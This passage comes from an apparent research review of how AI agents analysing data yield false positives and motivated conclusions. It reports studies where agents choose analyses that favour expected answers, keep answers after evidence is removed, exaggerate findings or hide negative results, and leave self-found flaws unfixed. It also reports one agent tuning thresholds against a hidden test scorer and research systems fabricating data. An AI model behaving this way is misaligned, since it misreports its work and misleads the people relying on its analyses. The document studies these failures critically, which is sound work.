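A sentence about earlier research also changed the verdicts. On a separate set of samples, most of which did contain a predictor, Opus endorsed its model in 32% of cases after reading that forecasting was very unlikely to work, and in 61% after reading that previous research had found a genuine signal. Some change is reasonable because previous research is evidence, but a manager who tells the agent about that research and then treats its verdict as further support is counting the same evidence twice.

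| Experiment on null data | Request | Main choices open to the agent | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Is the effect significant? | Adjustment for past history | 11% |
| Liu | Build a forecasting model, or conclude that none will work | Predictors and type of model | 16–44% |
| Gunsilius and colleagues | Find one compelling result | Outcome, date, participants and controls | 54–98% |

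Across the three studies, the false positive rate rises as the request becomes more suggestive and the range of choices widens. These two factors change together, and the studies also define a positive result differently, so comparing the studies can't separate the effect of the request from the effect of the choices.

### Why agents' own corrections fail

In the employment trials, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple testing, adjusting for a median of 312 to 378 tests. Luna corrected 58% of its findings. But only 7% to 25% of the reports, depending on the agent, gave the corrected p-value in the opening, so a manager who reads just the first paragraph would usually miss it.

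The corrections also have the deeper flaw mentioned earlier, that the list of tests depends on the data. Suppose the coffee discount had no effect, and the agent can test up to ten independent outcomes, one at a time. It uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. If the first outcome has a p-value below 0.05, the agent stops and truthfully says that it ran one test. Otherwise it tests a second outcome against a threshold of 0.025, a third against 0.0167, and so on until one succeeds. The chance that it reports a false finding is

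$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{10}\left(1-\frac{0.05}{j}\right)\approx 14\%.$$

The agent counted its tests correctly, but in some cases it ran only one because the first happened to be significant. To keep the false positive rate below 5%, it would have to correct for all ten tests from the start, using a threshold of 0.005 for each. Correcting for the number of tests also doesn't address forking paths, because an agent that picks the most striking outcome from a chart runs only one test.

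An example with real data shows that the count can be arbitrary. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Sol the data from Card and Krueger's study of the minimum wage and jobs in fast-food restaurants. Sol counted 26 specifications, and correcting for them raised its main p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the result was no longer statistically significant. When Sol repeated the task on random parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. In at least a quarter of those reruns, Sol chose an analysis that was not among the original 26, so the original list did not cover everything it might have reported.

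This argument means that self-correction can't guarantee a 5% error rate, but Liu found that the actual rate can be much lower. Liu added one sentence to the forecasting task, telling agents to report success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every specification they had evaluated. The agents decided how to account for them.

| Agent | False positives: without → with the rule | Real but weak predictor detected: without → with the rule |
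|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% |

(Liu reran Sol and Terra without the rule for this comparison, so their starting rates differ slightly from those above.)

The same rule produced very different standards of evidence in different models. It helped Opus a great deal. In samples of the same design, Opus's likelihood ratio rose from about 2 to about 12, although the second figure rests on only three false positives. Sol and Terra became too cautious. They detected 6% and 15% of the real predictors, while a standard test with a 1% false positive rate would have detected about 25%.

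The same model can apply different standards to similar evidence. Gunsilius and colleagues examined 49 datasets with a real effect on which Sol had reported the same analysis. Sol corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the runs and made no correction in the other nine. In some corrected runs it dropped findings with p-values between 0.003 and 0.02, while in three uncorrected runs it kept findings in that range. Whether Sol kept a real effect could therefore depend on whether it applied a correction in that run.

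### Checking whether an agent can tell signal from noise

Researchers can make null data by shuffling a real dataset. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) use this to test whether an agent's answer depends on the data at all. They shuffle each column separately, which destroys every relationship between columns, then compare the agent's answers on the shuffled and original data.

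Rewolinski and colleagues applied the method to 11 datasets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex answered on a scale from 0, a strong no, to 100, a strong yes. It analysed the original and shuffled versions of each dataset 100 times, and each run included one of five changes that should not affect a good analyst. They added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic labels, swapped the names around, or opened the question with a strong belief that the answer was yes or that it was no.

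An affirmative conclusion has to pass two checks. The Yes check requires the average answer on the original data to be significantly above 50. The Overlap check compares the distribution of answers on the original data, $f_{\text{real}}$, with the distribution on shuffled data, $f_{\text{null}}$:

$$\text{overlap}=\int \min\big(f_{\text{real}}(x),f_{\text{null}}(x)\big)\,dx.$$

An overlap of 0 means the two sets of answers are completely separate, and 1 means they are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues required an overlap below 0.2. Five datasets passed both checks and six failed at least one. Six of the 11 datasets are shown here.

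| Question | Average answer, shuffled data | Average answer, original data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get better ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
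| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |

In five of the six failures, the agent's average answer was already no, so the failures don't mean that it usually made false claims. Only the question about schools combined an average of yes with too much overlap. The problem there was that the agent's answers varied widely, which doesn't mean that the relationship is absent. The more worrying result is that at least one run on each of the 11 datasets answered yes, so a user who ran the agent once could have got a positive answer to any of these questions.

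The results also depend on what counts as passing. The mortgage question passed with an average answer of 53, barely above neutral. When Rewolinski and colleagues compared the original data with data containing a very weak relationship, instead of none, the mortgage and football datasets no longer passed.

Some of the agent's false positives on shuffled data were plain misreadings of its test results. In one run on the affairs data, two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, yet the agent concluded that children were associated with fewer affairs and answered 80. In other runs, it tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. On shuffled data about chimpanzees cracking nuts, it found no effect of age or of help from another chimpanzee, but it got a p-value of 0.012 for sex and answered with a weak yes.

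Asking an agent how stable its answer is doesn't replace these checks. A second agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 similar analyses would give a more positive answer. On shuffled data, the correlation between its estimates and the actual share was only 0.18.

On average, though, the agent answered no on the shuffled version of every dataset, which is far better than Luna's record in the employment trials. The agent had a specific question to answer and instructions to take statistical significance into account. Its null data were also easier, because shuffling every column separately removes all the relationships between columns. In the employment trials, education still predicted earnings, and only the effect of the programme was missing.

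### From finding a result to rechecking one

None of these false positive rates carries over directly to a recheck. The agents in the employment trials could look for an effect on any of nine outcomes, whereas the coffee agent has to answer a question about coffee sales. Having fewer choices should make false positives less common. But a recheck begins with a conclusion that the agent may defend, which the agents in these experiments didn't have, and that could raise the rate.

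In practice, people also combine the two requests, asking for a second look at a result they already have while telling the agent what they hope it will find. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse product experiments. Some users asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant result, or whether they could justify removing a particular date that kept the result from being significant. In some sessions the agent recommended removing readings from unfavourable days, much as the coffee agent dropped its two holiday weeks.

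## Experiments in which agents already know the expected answer

The coffee agent expects a price cut to raise sales even if the manager gives no hint, so it could report a rise whatever its analysis shows. Zhang and Li (*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, 2026) measured how often something like this happens by editing the data behind questions that agents could mostly answer from memory.

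They used 18 multiple-choice questions based on published single-cell studies, which measure how active each gene is in individual cells. For each question, they prepared altered copies of the data files. In one copy, they only shuffled the data and renamed the cells, which left the evidence intact. In another, they removed the evidence, for instance by deleting a gene. In a third, they reversed the evidence so that the data supported a different option. They chose in advance the statistic that should settle each question, and recomputed it on every copy to make sure the edit had worked.

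PECAM1 is the answer to one question, about which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the files, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing and chose it anyway, as "the only option left". Opus also answered PECAM1 when given the reversed copy, in which PECAM1 and another option, PAX7, had swapped values so that PAX7 looked like the marker.

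Six agents worked on this question in a total of 16 runs. All 16 runs gave PECAM1 both on the original data and after the deletion. Only the three runs by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reported that the data were not enough to answer the question. Those three also switched to PAX7 after the swap, as did two runs by GPT-5.6 Terra. The Terra runs had probably reached PECAM1 by elimination, since the other options are well-known markers of other cells.

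Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) as the share of runs in which an agent answers correctly on the original data and also responds to both edits. If $a(E)$ is the answer on the original data $E$, $c$ is the correct option and $c'$ is the option that the reversed data support, then

$$\text{EGA}=\Pr\big[a(E)=c\ \text{ and }\ \big(a(E_{\text{withdrawn}})\neq a(E)\ \text{or flagged}\big)\ \text{ and }\ a(E_{\text{reversed}})=c'\big].$$

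"Flagged" means the agent said the withdrawn data do not support an answer. On the PECAM1 question, accuracy is 16 out of 16, but EGA is 3 out of 16.

Across all 18 questions, three Claude models were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without any data files. Their EGA was 41%. After a withdrawal, they said in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. After a reversal, they followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

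A low EGA can have causes other than bad reasoning. The forced choice accounts for some of it. When Zhang and Li added the option that the data were insufficient, the Claude models chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never on the original data. An expert also has good reason to distrust a file that contradicts well-established biology. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 found that the file showed a gene known from the retina's rod cells as most active in cone cells. It concluded that the column was probably mislabelled and said that it had answered "from known biology, not from the RHO data", which lets a reader judge the answer on that basis. The PECAM1 question is about what researchers used, which editing a file doesn't change, so it even favours the original answer.

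But in most runs where the agent kept its original answer after a reversal, it never mentioned a conflict. The agents also followed reversals only slightly more often (67%) when the new pattern was biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types.

### Why one run can't show where an answer came from

Opus's log on the original PECAM1 data looked like careful work, with no sign that Opus would give the same answer without the gene. Zhang and Li prove that this problem is general. For any log and answer, two agents could both produce them on the original data, but only one would change its answer if someone reversed the evidence. As with forking paths, the difference lies in what the agents would have done with different data, so no method of scoring the original log alone can distinguish them.

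The manager could test the coffee agent by swapping the labels of the discount shops and the comparison shops in a copy of the data. A rise of 4% should then turn into a fall of about 4%. If the agent still reports a rise, its answer isn't coming from the sales figures.

Such a test needs a judge that does not grade against the expected answer. Zhang and Li gave a language model the official answers and the logs of runs on the reversed data, but did not tell it that the data had been edited. In nearly nine out of ten comparisons, the model gave a higher score to a run that kept the official answer than to one that followed the data.

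### Hiding the names

To test whether prior knowledge caused these failures, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten of the questions and their data with a meaningless code. The table shows the results for the Claude models.

| Ten gene questions | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Accuracy with no data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
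| Score for the original answer after a reversal | 36% | 4% |
| Score for the original answer after a withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Accuracy on the original data hardly changed, so the agents had been able to analyse these files all along. When they could see the names, they often didn't base their answers on the analysis.

These figures also give a rough likelihood ratio for an agent's answer. With names shown, the agents gave the original answer about 2.6 times as often when the data supported it as when the data supported something else (94% against 36%). With names hidden, the ratio was about 23. When the comparison was instead with data that no longer contained the relevant evidence, the ratio was only 1.2 with names shown and 1.8 with names hidden. The 1.8 is low because the agents could still rule out the other options and pick the gene they couldn't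 find.

With names visible, agents followed reversals about as often on questions they had answered correctly without data (62%) as on the others (57%). This fits the explanation less well, because if knowledge competes with the data, agents should follow reversals less often where they knew the answer. The questions differ in other ways, though, so the experiment with hidden names is the better test. That test is also imperfect, because hiding a gene's name removes information about what the gene does. With only 18 questions, the percentages are imprecise, and the 95% interval for how often Opus followed reversals runs from 39% to 80%.

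### Describing the expected plot

Prior knowledge can also distort how a model reads a result it has just produced. Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, secretly altered well-known datasets and asked models to plot them and describe the plots. In one standard car dataset, they reversed the horsepower values, so more powerful cars appeared to use less fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all plotted the altered data but described the usual pattern, in which fuel economy falls as horsepower rises.

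Couch and Altman (2026) report in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* that the same three models described 67% to 85% of plots correctly when the columns had generic names. They described only around one in ten correctly on the altered famous datasets, so poor plot reading alone doesn't explain those errors. They scored 50% to 65% on invented datasets with suggestive names, such as study hours and exam scores.

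Couch and Altman let Claude Opus 4.5 think for longer, gave it a private notepad, and had a separate model describe the plot first, but none of this raised its score on the altered datasets above about 10%. Even when they started Claude's reply with the correct description, Claude went on to contradict it.

Newer models do far better. Claude Fable 5 scored 73% on the altered datasets in June 2026, and most of its failures were on samples that its safety filter had passed to an older model. The test is now close to solved, but it is an easy one, since the model describes a single plot right after making it. Couch and Altman say that even the best models still struggle to notice surprising patterns in long, messy sessions. The software company Posit (2026), which also published their results on its blog, describes a follow-up test in which adding a fitted model to a plot made AI models much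 less likely to notice an oddity in the data. A coffee agent that draws a trend line through weekly sales before looking at the points may therefore miss the holiday slump.

### Rechecks of published findings

An agent that reanalyses a published study can know the expected answer from memory, from a copy of the paper, or just from the wording of the claim it is testing. If its result matches the original, the agent may have been aiming for that answer. Researchers have run such reanalyses with the original result fully visible, partly hidden, or removed.

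In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data and paper for each of 180 published studies, along with a one-sentence claim that stated the direction of the effect. Among the 169 studies with a usable estimate, Opus reached the original conclusion in 80% and came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect size in 24%.

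Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of these studies. They reached the original conclusion in 83% of them, and Opus did so in 95%. Opus's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the original ones but only at 0.11 with the human analysts'. An agent would produce this pattern if it aimed at the published result, or if it followed the published method more closely than people do. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest the second explanation. The human analysts also had the full paper, so access to the result can't by itself explain the difference.

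Holtdirk and colleagues varied how much of the paper Opus could read. The share of close matches was 24% with the full paper, 24% without the methods section and 22% with only the abstract. This is little evidence about whether Opus aimed for the expected answer, because it always had the claim and its direction, and abstracts usually give the main result. A more useful comparison would replace the claim with a neutral question about whether two variables are related and in which direction.

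Some evidence suggests that Opus was not simply copying the published numbers. For some studies, the only available data came from a later replication, and Opus matched the original effect less often in these cases. If it had been copying, it would have matched equally well whichever data it had. Telling Opus to act as a supportive or a sceptical reviewer changed the share of close matches by only 4 percentage points.

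Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, hid the published results from their agents, because agents in early versions of the system had often copied results they could see. The agents got the original data, a description of the methods without numbers or conclusions, and empty copies of the results tables, but never saw the paper or its code. Kohler and colleagues also checked the logs for forbidden files and for results that agents had typed straight into their code.

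The test used 48 social science papers that other researchers had already reproduced. Depending on the agent, 75% to 91% of the estimated coefficients had the same sign as the original. For the best agent, over 80% were within 1.96 standard errors of the original coefficients, using the original papers' standard errors.

These agents weren't shown the published numbers, so they could aim for them only if they remembered them from training. Results didn't differ significantly between five papers published before the models' knowledge cutoff and five published after it, but that is a small sample. The agents could still have aimed for the expected sign, since a research question and a table's row labels often reveal it. Kohler and colleagues point out that always guessing "positive" would get 68% of the signs right, but a model that knows the literature could probably do better. The right baseline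 is the same model's guesses without the data, as in Zhang and Li's experiment. Coefficient sizes are stronger evidence than signs because they are much harder to guess.

Seeing the original paper made agents worse at recognising when a result could not be calculated. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex 221 questions about results from 54 papers, along with the original code and data. Ten of the questions were impossible because the data were missing. Both agents recognised this every time without the paper, but when they had it, Claude Code did so in 63% of attempts and Codex in 90%. In the other attempts, they tended to report the number printed in the paper.

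The forced choice can't explain this result as it did the one for the missing gene. *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, an earlier draft of the same study by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, includes an example of an impossible question, with the instruction to answer "No Data" if the agent can't reproduce the result. But the example begins "Based on Figure 5", so an agent that has the paper might think it only has to read the figure. The 63% is 19 of 30 attempts, from three runs of each of ten questions.

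The draft also tests a prompt that told agents to try other defensible approaches and select the results closest to the paper's. Under this prompt, Claude Code recognised the impossible questions in 70% of attempts and Codex in 60%. The agents also had the paper in these runs, and the paper alone had already lowered Claude Code's score from 100% to 63%, so there is no sign that the instruction made Claude Code any worse. The draft, however, compares the 70% with the 100% scored without the paper. Codex's fall from 90% to 60% does suggest that the instruction had an effect.

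Alizadeh and colleagues' study of immigration and social policy came closest to isolating the effect of seeing the expected answer. They asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 article and gave them one of five levels of information. The first level included only the research question. The next three added the methods, then the published results table, then the original code, and the last gave the agents everything, including web access. Once given the table, either agent could have scored 100% by copying it, but neither did. Claude Code matched 17.2% of the odds ratios to three decimals without the table and 14.7% with it, while Codex matched 58.1% without it and 56.9% with it. Both reached 100% once they had the code.

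On a stricter measure, however, Codex matched the odds ratio, z-score and significance marker together in 1.1% of cases with "methods only" and 39.4% with the table. The paper isn't consistent about which level "methods only" refers to. Codex runs also varied widely around the average. Two reproduced nearly every number, while others reproduced almost none. Alizadeh and colleagues think the successful runs happened to recover the original software's estimation routine and rounding. Those runs may also have checked their guesses about the method against the table until the numbers agreed. That would be working towards the expected answer, though in a reproduction it could also be a sensible way to work out the original method.

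Agents copied a visible result in some of these experiments and ignored it in others. They may use the published number mainly when they can't calculate one themselves, which would explain the results for the impossible questions and the 72 coefficients. It may not explain the copying that Kohler and colleagues saw, because their agents had data to work with. The experiments also used different models and instructions, so this explanation is only a guess.

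Hiding the original result from agents is safer for an independent recheck, and has little downside if the paper describes its methods well. Kohler and colleagues attribute most of their agents' mismatches to papers that left out details of the method. In those cases, seeing the results might have helped the agents choose between possible methods. But if agents use the original result to settle unclear choices, their agreement with it can't count as new evidence.

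### Recalling an answer and defending one

An agent that recalls an answer gives it regardless of the data, while an agent that defends a conclusion treats results differently depending on whether they support it. In the coffee example, either behavior leads to "confirmed", because the agent's earlier finding matches the usual expectation about a price cut.

When the first finding was surprising, a recheck should show whether the agent is recalling the expected answer or defending its earlier work. Suppose the agent first reported that a discount lowered sales. Its recheck should drift back towards a rise if it relies on recall, but confirm the fall if it defends its work. Hiding the names should also distinguish the two explanations. An agent that sees only "product X" and "treatment" has no usual answer to recall, but it can still see its earlier report and defend it.

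The plot-reading test contains a small example of the first case. When Couch and Altman began Opus 4.5's reply with a correct but surprising description, the model contradicted it and gave the expected pattern. In the latitude experiment, a model that could see its own first answer tended to keep it. Opus 4.5 seems instead to have followed its expectations over the words already in its reply, but it hadn't written those words itself. Couch and Altman don't say how often the model contradicted the description.

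An agent can also defend an expectation from training through its choice of analysis. The vaccination and alcohol experiment in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* could detect this. Agents received 20,000 invented health records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers were the same whether the exposure was called alcohol or COVID-19 vaccination. All four agents considered alcohol a more likely cause than vaccination.

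In one version of the data, the exposure was harmful. Adjusting for patients' earlier health gave the correct odds ratio, about 1.8 to 1.9. If an agent mistakenly also adjusted for clinic visits and medication after the exposure, the estimated harm shrank or disappeared. In the other version, the exposure was harmless, and the same mistake made it look harmful. The table shows how often each agent's final answer relied on the mistaken adjustment.

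| Agent | Vaccine: mistake hides harm | Vaccine: mistake creates harm | Alcohol: mistake hides harm | Alcohol: mistake creates harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Opus and GLM adjusted for later clinic visits in about two thirds or more of the vaccine runs where the adjustment cleared the vaccine, and never where it incriminated the vaccine. An agent that simply believed later visits matter more in vaccine studies would have adjusted for them in both versions. Recall doesn't explain the difference either, because an agent that just gave the known answer would have no need to change its analysis.

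The results for alcohol are weaker. Only Gemini made the mistake more often when the mistake supported the expected harm, and GLM did the opposite. The change in where agents searched longer, mentioned earlier, is also less striking than it sounds, because the difference was tiny when the correct model showed no harm. In that case, Opus ran an average of 1.5 further commands for the vaccine and 1.7 for alcohol after fitting the correct model. When the model showed harm, it ran 4.5 for the vaccine and 1.1 for alcohol.

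Some extra suspicion of an odds ratio of 1.8 for a vaccine was also reasonable, but the agents "fixed" the result with an adjustment they would not have accepted if it had pointed the other way. Clearer instructions reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. GLM concluded that the vaccine was harmful in 12% of runs with the original task, 28% when the prompt specified the total effect, and 46% when the data description also labelled the later measurements as "post-exposure". It concluded that alcohol was harmful in every run.

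GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that an agent can rely on recall without using its analysis to defend an expected answer. In Zhang and Li's experiment, it answered 81% of the questions without any data, and its evidence-grounded accuracy was only 33%. In the cancer experiment, it never chose the mistaken adjustment, and its reasoning often applied one fixed rule regardless of the intermediate results. The contrast is imperfect because Sol's conclusions did depend on the country's name in an election task from the same paper, and because picking from four options is very different from an open analysis. Still, a model that passes a test for one of these problems could easily have the other.

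## What the records of agents' research work show

In the experiments described so far, researchers gave agents a belief, a leading request or a question with a familiar answer. Other researchers have given agents scientific problems without assigning them a view, then read the traces. A trace is the full log of what an agent wrote, what it ran and the output it received, including results it never reported.

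### Evidence that agents gathered but didn't use

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific areas, such as simulating materials and identifying unknown compounds. They analysed the reasoning in 626 traces. A language model labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence and judgements in each trace and linked them, for example by connecting a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicted. The researchers searched the resulting graphs for patterns of good and bad reasoning.

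In 68% of traces, the agent gathered at least one piece of evidence that it never used. Evidence against a hypothesis led the agent to a new one in 26% of traces, and the agent tested a hypothesis in several independent ways in only 7%.

The three models are old, and the results differ a lot between them. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, in 2025.

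| Share of traces in which the agent... | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| left some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| changed its hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |

Sonnet, the best performer of the three, left evidence unused most often and also revised its hypotheses most often. This may be partly because stronger models produced more hypotheses and evidence per trace, and a single unused result is enough for a trace to count towards the 68%. If an agent overlooked one result in ten at random, 41% of traces with five results would contain at least one unused result, compared with 79% of traces with fifteen.

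An agent may also ignore evidence that would help it. In one case, Sonnet requested a list of molecules with a given formula and received 20 candidates, including the correct one. It then tried structures one by one without consulting the list. This looks more like carelessness than an attempt to defend an answer.

The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which the agent had no reason to revise its hypothesis because nothing contradicted it. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* that even when the evidence is clear, the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan". The figures for Sonnet don't support a claim that strong, because it revised a hypothesis in nearly twice as many traces as it left a contradiction unresolved. For GPT-4o the two were about equally common. One trace can contain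 both, so these figures don't show how often an agent revised its hypothesis when something contradicted it.

Some of the unresolved contradictions do look like defence. Sonnet had to identify a compound from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, where the size of a signal indicates how many hydrogen atoms produced it. Its simulated spectrum of its preferred candidate, an isopropyl ester, had a signal from six hydrogens where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. Sonnet wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but soon afterwards submitted that ester as its final answer, on the grounds that simulations can have errors. They can, but Sonnet gave no reason to think this one did. It had to submit something, though, so it may have had no better candidate.

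### Flaws that agents found and left in

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, studied newer models on longer projects. They turned 100 published papers into research tasks. Each task described what the field already knew and what remained unexplained, but omitted the paper's method and findings. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each attempted all 100 tasks. An agent had to form a hypothesis, search the literature, run an analysis and write a paper, then review that paper as a sceptical referee would.

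Human experts read traces to develop a list of 45 failure patterns. An agent running Claude Opus 5 then judged all 800 traces, with access to the code, data and logs as well as the reports. Six of the patterns are closely related to motivated analysis or rechecking.

| Failure pattern | Share of traces | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a severe flaw in its own review but didn't fix it | 82.5% | 60% | 92% |
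| Exaggerated findings or concealed negative results | 78% | 69% | 88% |
| Missed a fatal flaw in its own review | 63% | 49% | 77% |
| Acknowledged counterevidence but ignored it in the conclusion | 61% | 44% | 73% |
| Fitted the design or analysis to a predefined outcome | 39% | 19% | 55% |
| Confirmation bias | 32% | 24% | 42% |

Fei and colleagues define confirmation bias as focusing on favourable data while ignoring failed checks and counterevidence. The judge reported it with qualifications in another 20% of traces. More capable models did not reliably do better. Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of fitting its work to a predefined outcome, and the much smaller GPT-5 mini had the lowest.

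The example of confirmation bias comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which generated its own data to test how accurately models can detect slipping. Accuracy was 100% on an early version of the data. The agent then made the slip signals much weaker, so that no model exceeded 85%, and announced that its hypothesis was refuted. In its discussion, the agent called it "plausible" that its synthetic data might be harder than real data, but dismissed this objection with three arguments that didn't address it. One was that models scored 100% on a separate condition with no touch at all.

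Fei and colleagues consider the early perfect score direct evidence that the agent engineered the negative result. That may be too strong, because a score of 100% can be a good reason to make a test harder. But the agent's choice of signal strength largely determined the final accuracy, so the experiment couldn't show what is achievable on real data. Agents can also defend negative results, and by the end this one was protecting the conclusion that its own hypothesis had failed.

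In another project, an agent reported that a simple model forecast the energy use of heating and cooling systems with 22.4% less error than a neural network. But the neural network explained less than 8% of the variation in the data. In its review, the agent called the network "almost certainly broken" and the main finding "uninterpretable", yet the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure. The agent could have retrained the network or compared the simple model with a naive forecast, but did neither.

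These reviews rarely raised false alarms. The judge found only three traces in which an agent invented a flaw or mistook correct work for an error, and all three were borderline. Error reports from Luo and colleagues' terminal agents were also usually right, but they often led to no repair. It therefore makes sense for a manager to read any objections in an agent's recheck, even if the agent ignores them in its conclusion.

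The 82.5% is weaker evidence of the agents' inclinations than it seems. The instructions required every agent to name the weakest point in its paper and the evidence that would change the verdict, so a conscientious agent would nearly always write down a flaw. The instructions didn't require the agent to revise the paper afterwards, but they did call for a conclusion that "hedge[d] honestly" if the evidence was weak, so the agents had some reason to change at least that sentence. An explicit instruction to fix the flaw or withdraw the claim might lower the rate a lot, but Fei and colleagues didn't test one.

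The judge's instructions probably raised the rates too. They told it to count it as a problem when an agent named a flaw but didn't correct it. The judge also normally had to find at least 28 separate problems in a trace, including three in the review stage. If it found too few, it had to try again and find at least five more than before. With such a quota, the judge will tend to include doubtful cases. The quota was broadly the same for every model, so it affects comparisons between models less than it affects the percentages themselves.

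### Explanations that the agents' own data contradicted

An agent can also defend a sound result with a faulty explanation. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, tested this with a simulated particle detector buried in ice. The detector records flashes of light when a muon or an electron passes, and the agents had to find a way to use the light's arrival times to tell the two particles apart. Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the task 20 times and two Gemini 2.5 models four times each. In 7 of the 28 runs, the method worked where the agent had demonstrated it, but the agent's own data contradicted its explanation or its claim about how widely the method applied.

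Five of the Opus agents received a background note that falsely claimed electrons produce a larger share of their light early. All five measured the opposite and said so. Both Gemini agents that received the note also rejected the claim.

One of those five Opus agents then defended its own method with claims that its data didn't support. It chose to measure the spread of the arrival times, and wrote that a muon's light is inherently spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its explanation predicted the clearest difference between muons and electrons at 10 metres, but its own table showed a spread there of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons. It also dismissed the share of early light as an unreliable measure, even though its table showed muons ahead of electrons at all three distances.

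One of the Gemini agents came closer to explaining away an unwelcome result. It had also chosen the spread of arrival times as its measure, and this was larger for muons at 10 and 20 metres but smaller at 25. The agent reported the reversal, blamed it on light scattering in the ice, and called the measure "robust". When Eulig pooled data from many runs, muons had the larger spread at 25 metres too, so the reversal was a fluke. The agent was right that muons usually have the larger spread, but it had no evidence that scattering caused the reversal. Simulating more events at 25 metres would have been a better response.

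Three of the seven cases are weaker examples of defence because the agents had never seen the number that contradicts them. They misread what their measure of early light captured, and Eulig calculated the contradicting number from their data afterwards. In the other four cases, that number was already in the agent's results.

The rate of 7 in 28 depends heavily on which runs are counted. In seven runs the agent didn't explain its final method, so it couldn't give a wrong explanation. In seven others, the instructions supplied a sound method and the physics behind it. In the remaining 14, the agents had to find a method and chose to explain it, and half of them gave a wrong explanation. Eulig, who classified the runs alone, presents the results as evidence that the problem exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

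The false claim about early light was very easy to check, since the instructions told the agents to calculate the quantity it concerned. Nobody asked them to test their own explanations in the same way. The result is therefore not clear evidence that agents scrutinise other people's claims more than their own, although that would fit the latitude experiment. To test whether ownership made the difference, Eulig would have had to give some agents another agent's method and explanation to assess.

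### Selection in research systems and at work

Agents can select favourable results even when nobody has asked for a particular finding. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues audited two systems that carry out machine learning research, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2. Shah reported at a conference in May 2026 that both had made up data and had run experiments several times but reported only the best outcome, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The team had to investigate closely to find these problems, so a researcher using such a system could publish the results without knowing about them.

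One of Fei and colleagues' traces shows such a selection. GLM-5.2 had to build classifiers for three datasets and could submit its predictions to a scoring service that held the hidden test answers. It wrote a script that tried one decision threshold after another, sent the resulting predictions to the service and kept the thresholds with the highest test accuracy. It called the service 128 times. The classifiers were legitimate, but the hidden test, like the reused holdout in Dwork and colleagues' simulation, was no longer an independent check.

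Fei and colleagues put this case in a category for leaking test data, fitting to the scorer or cherry-picking results, which applied to 10% of traces. But only 30 of their 100 tasks gave the agent an explicit target. If all the cases came from those tasks, the rate there would be about a third. An average over many kinds of task can therefore understate how common the problem is where agents have the opportunity.

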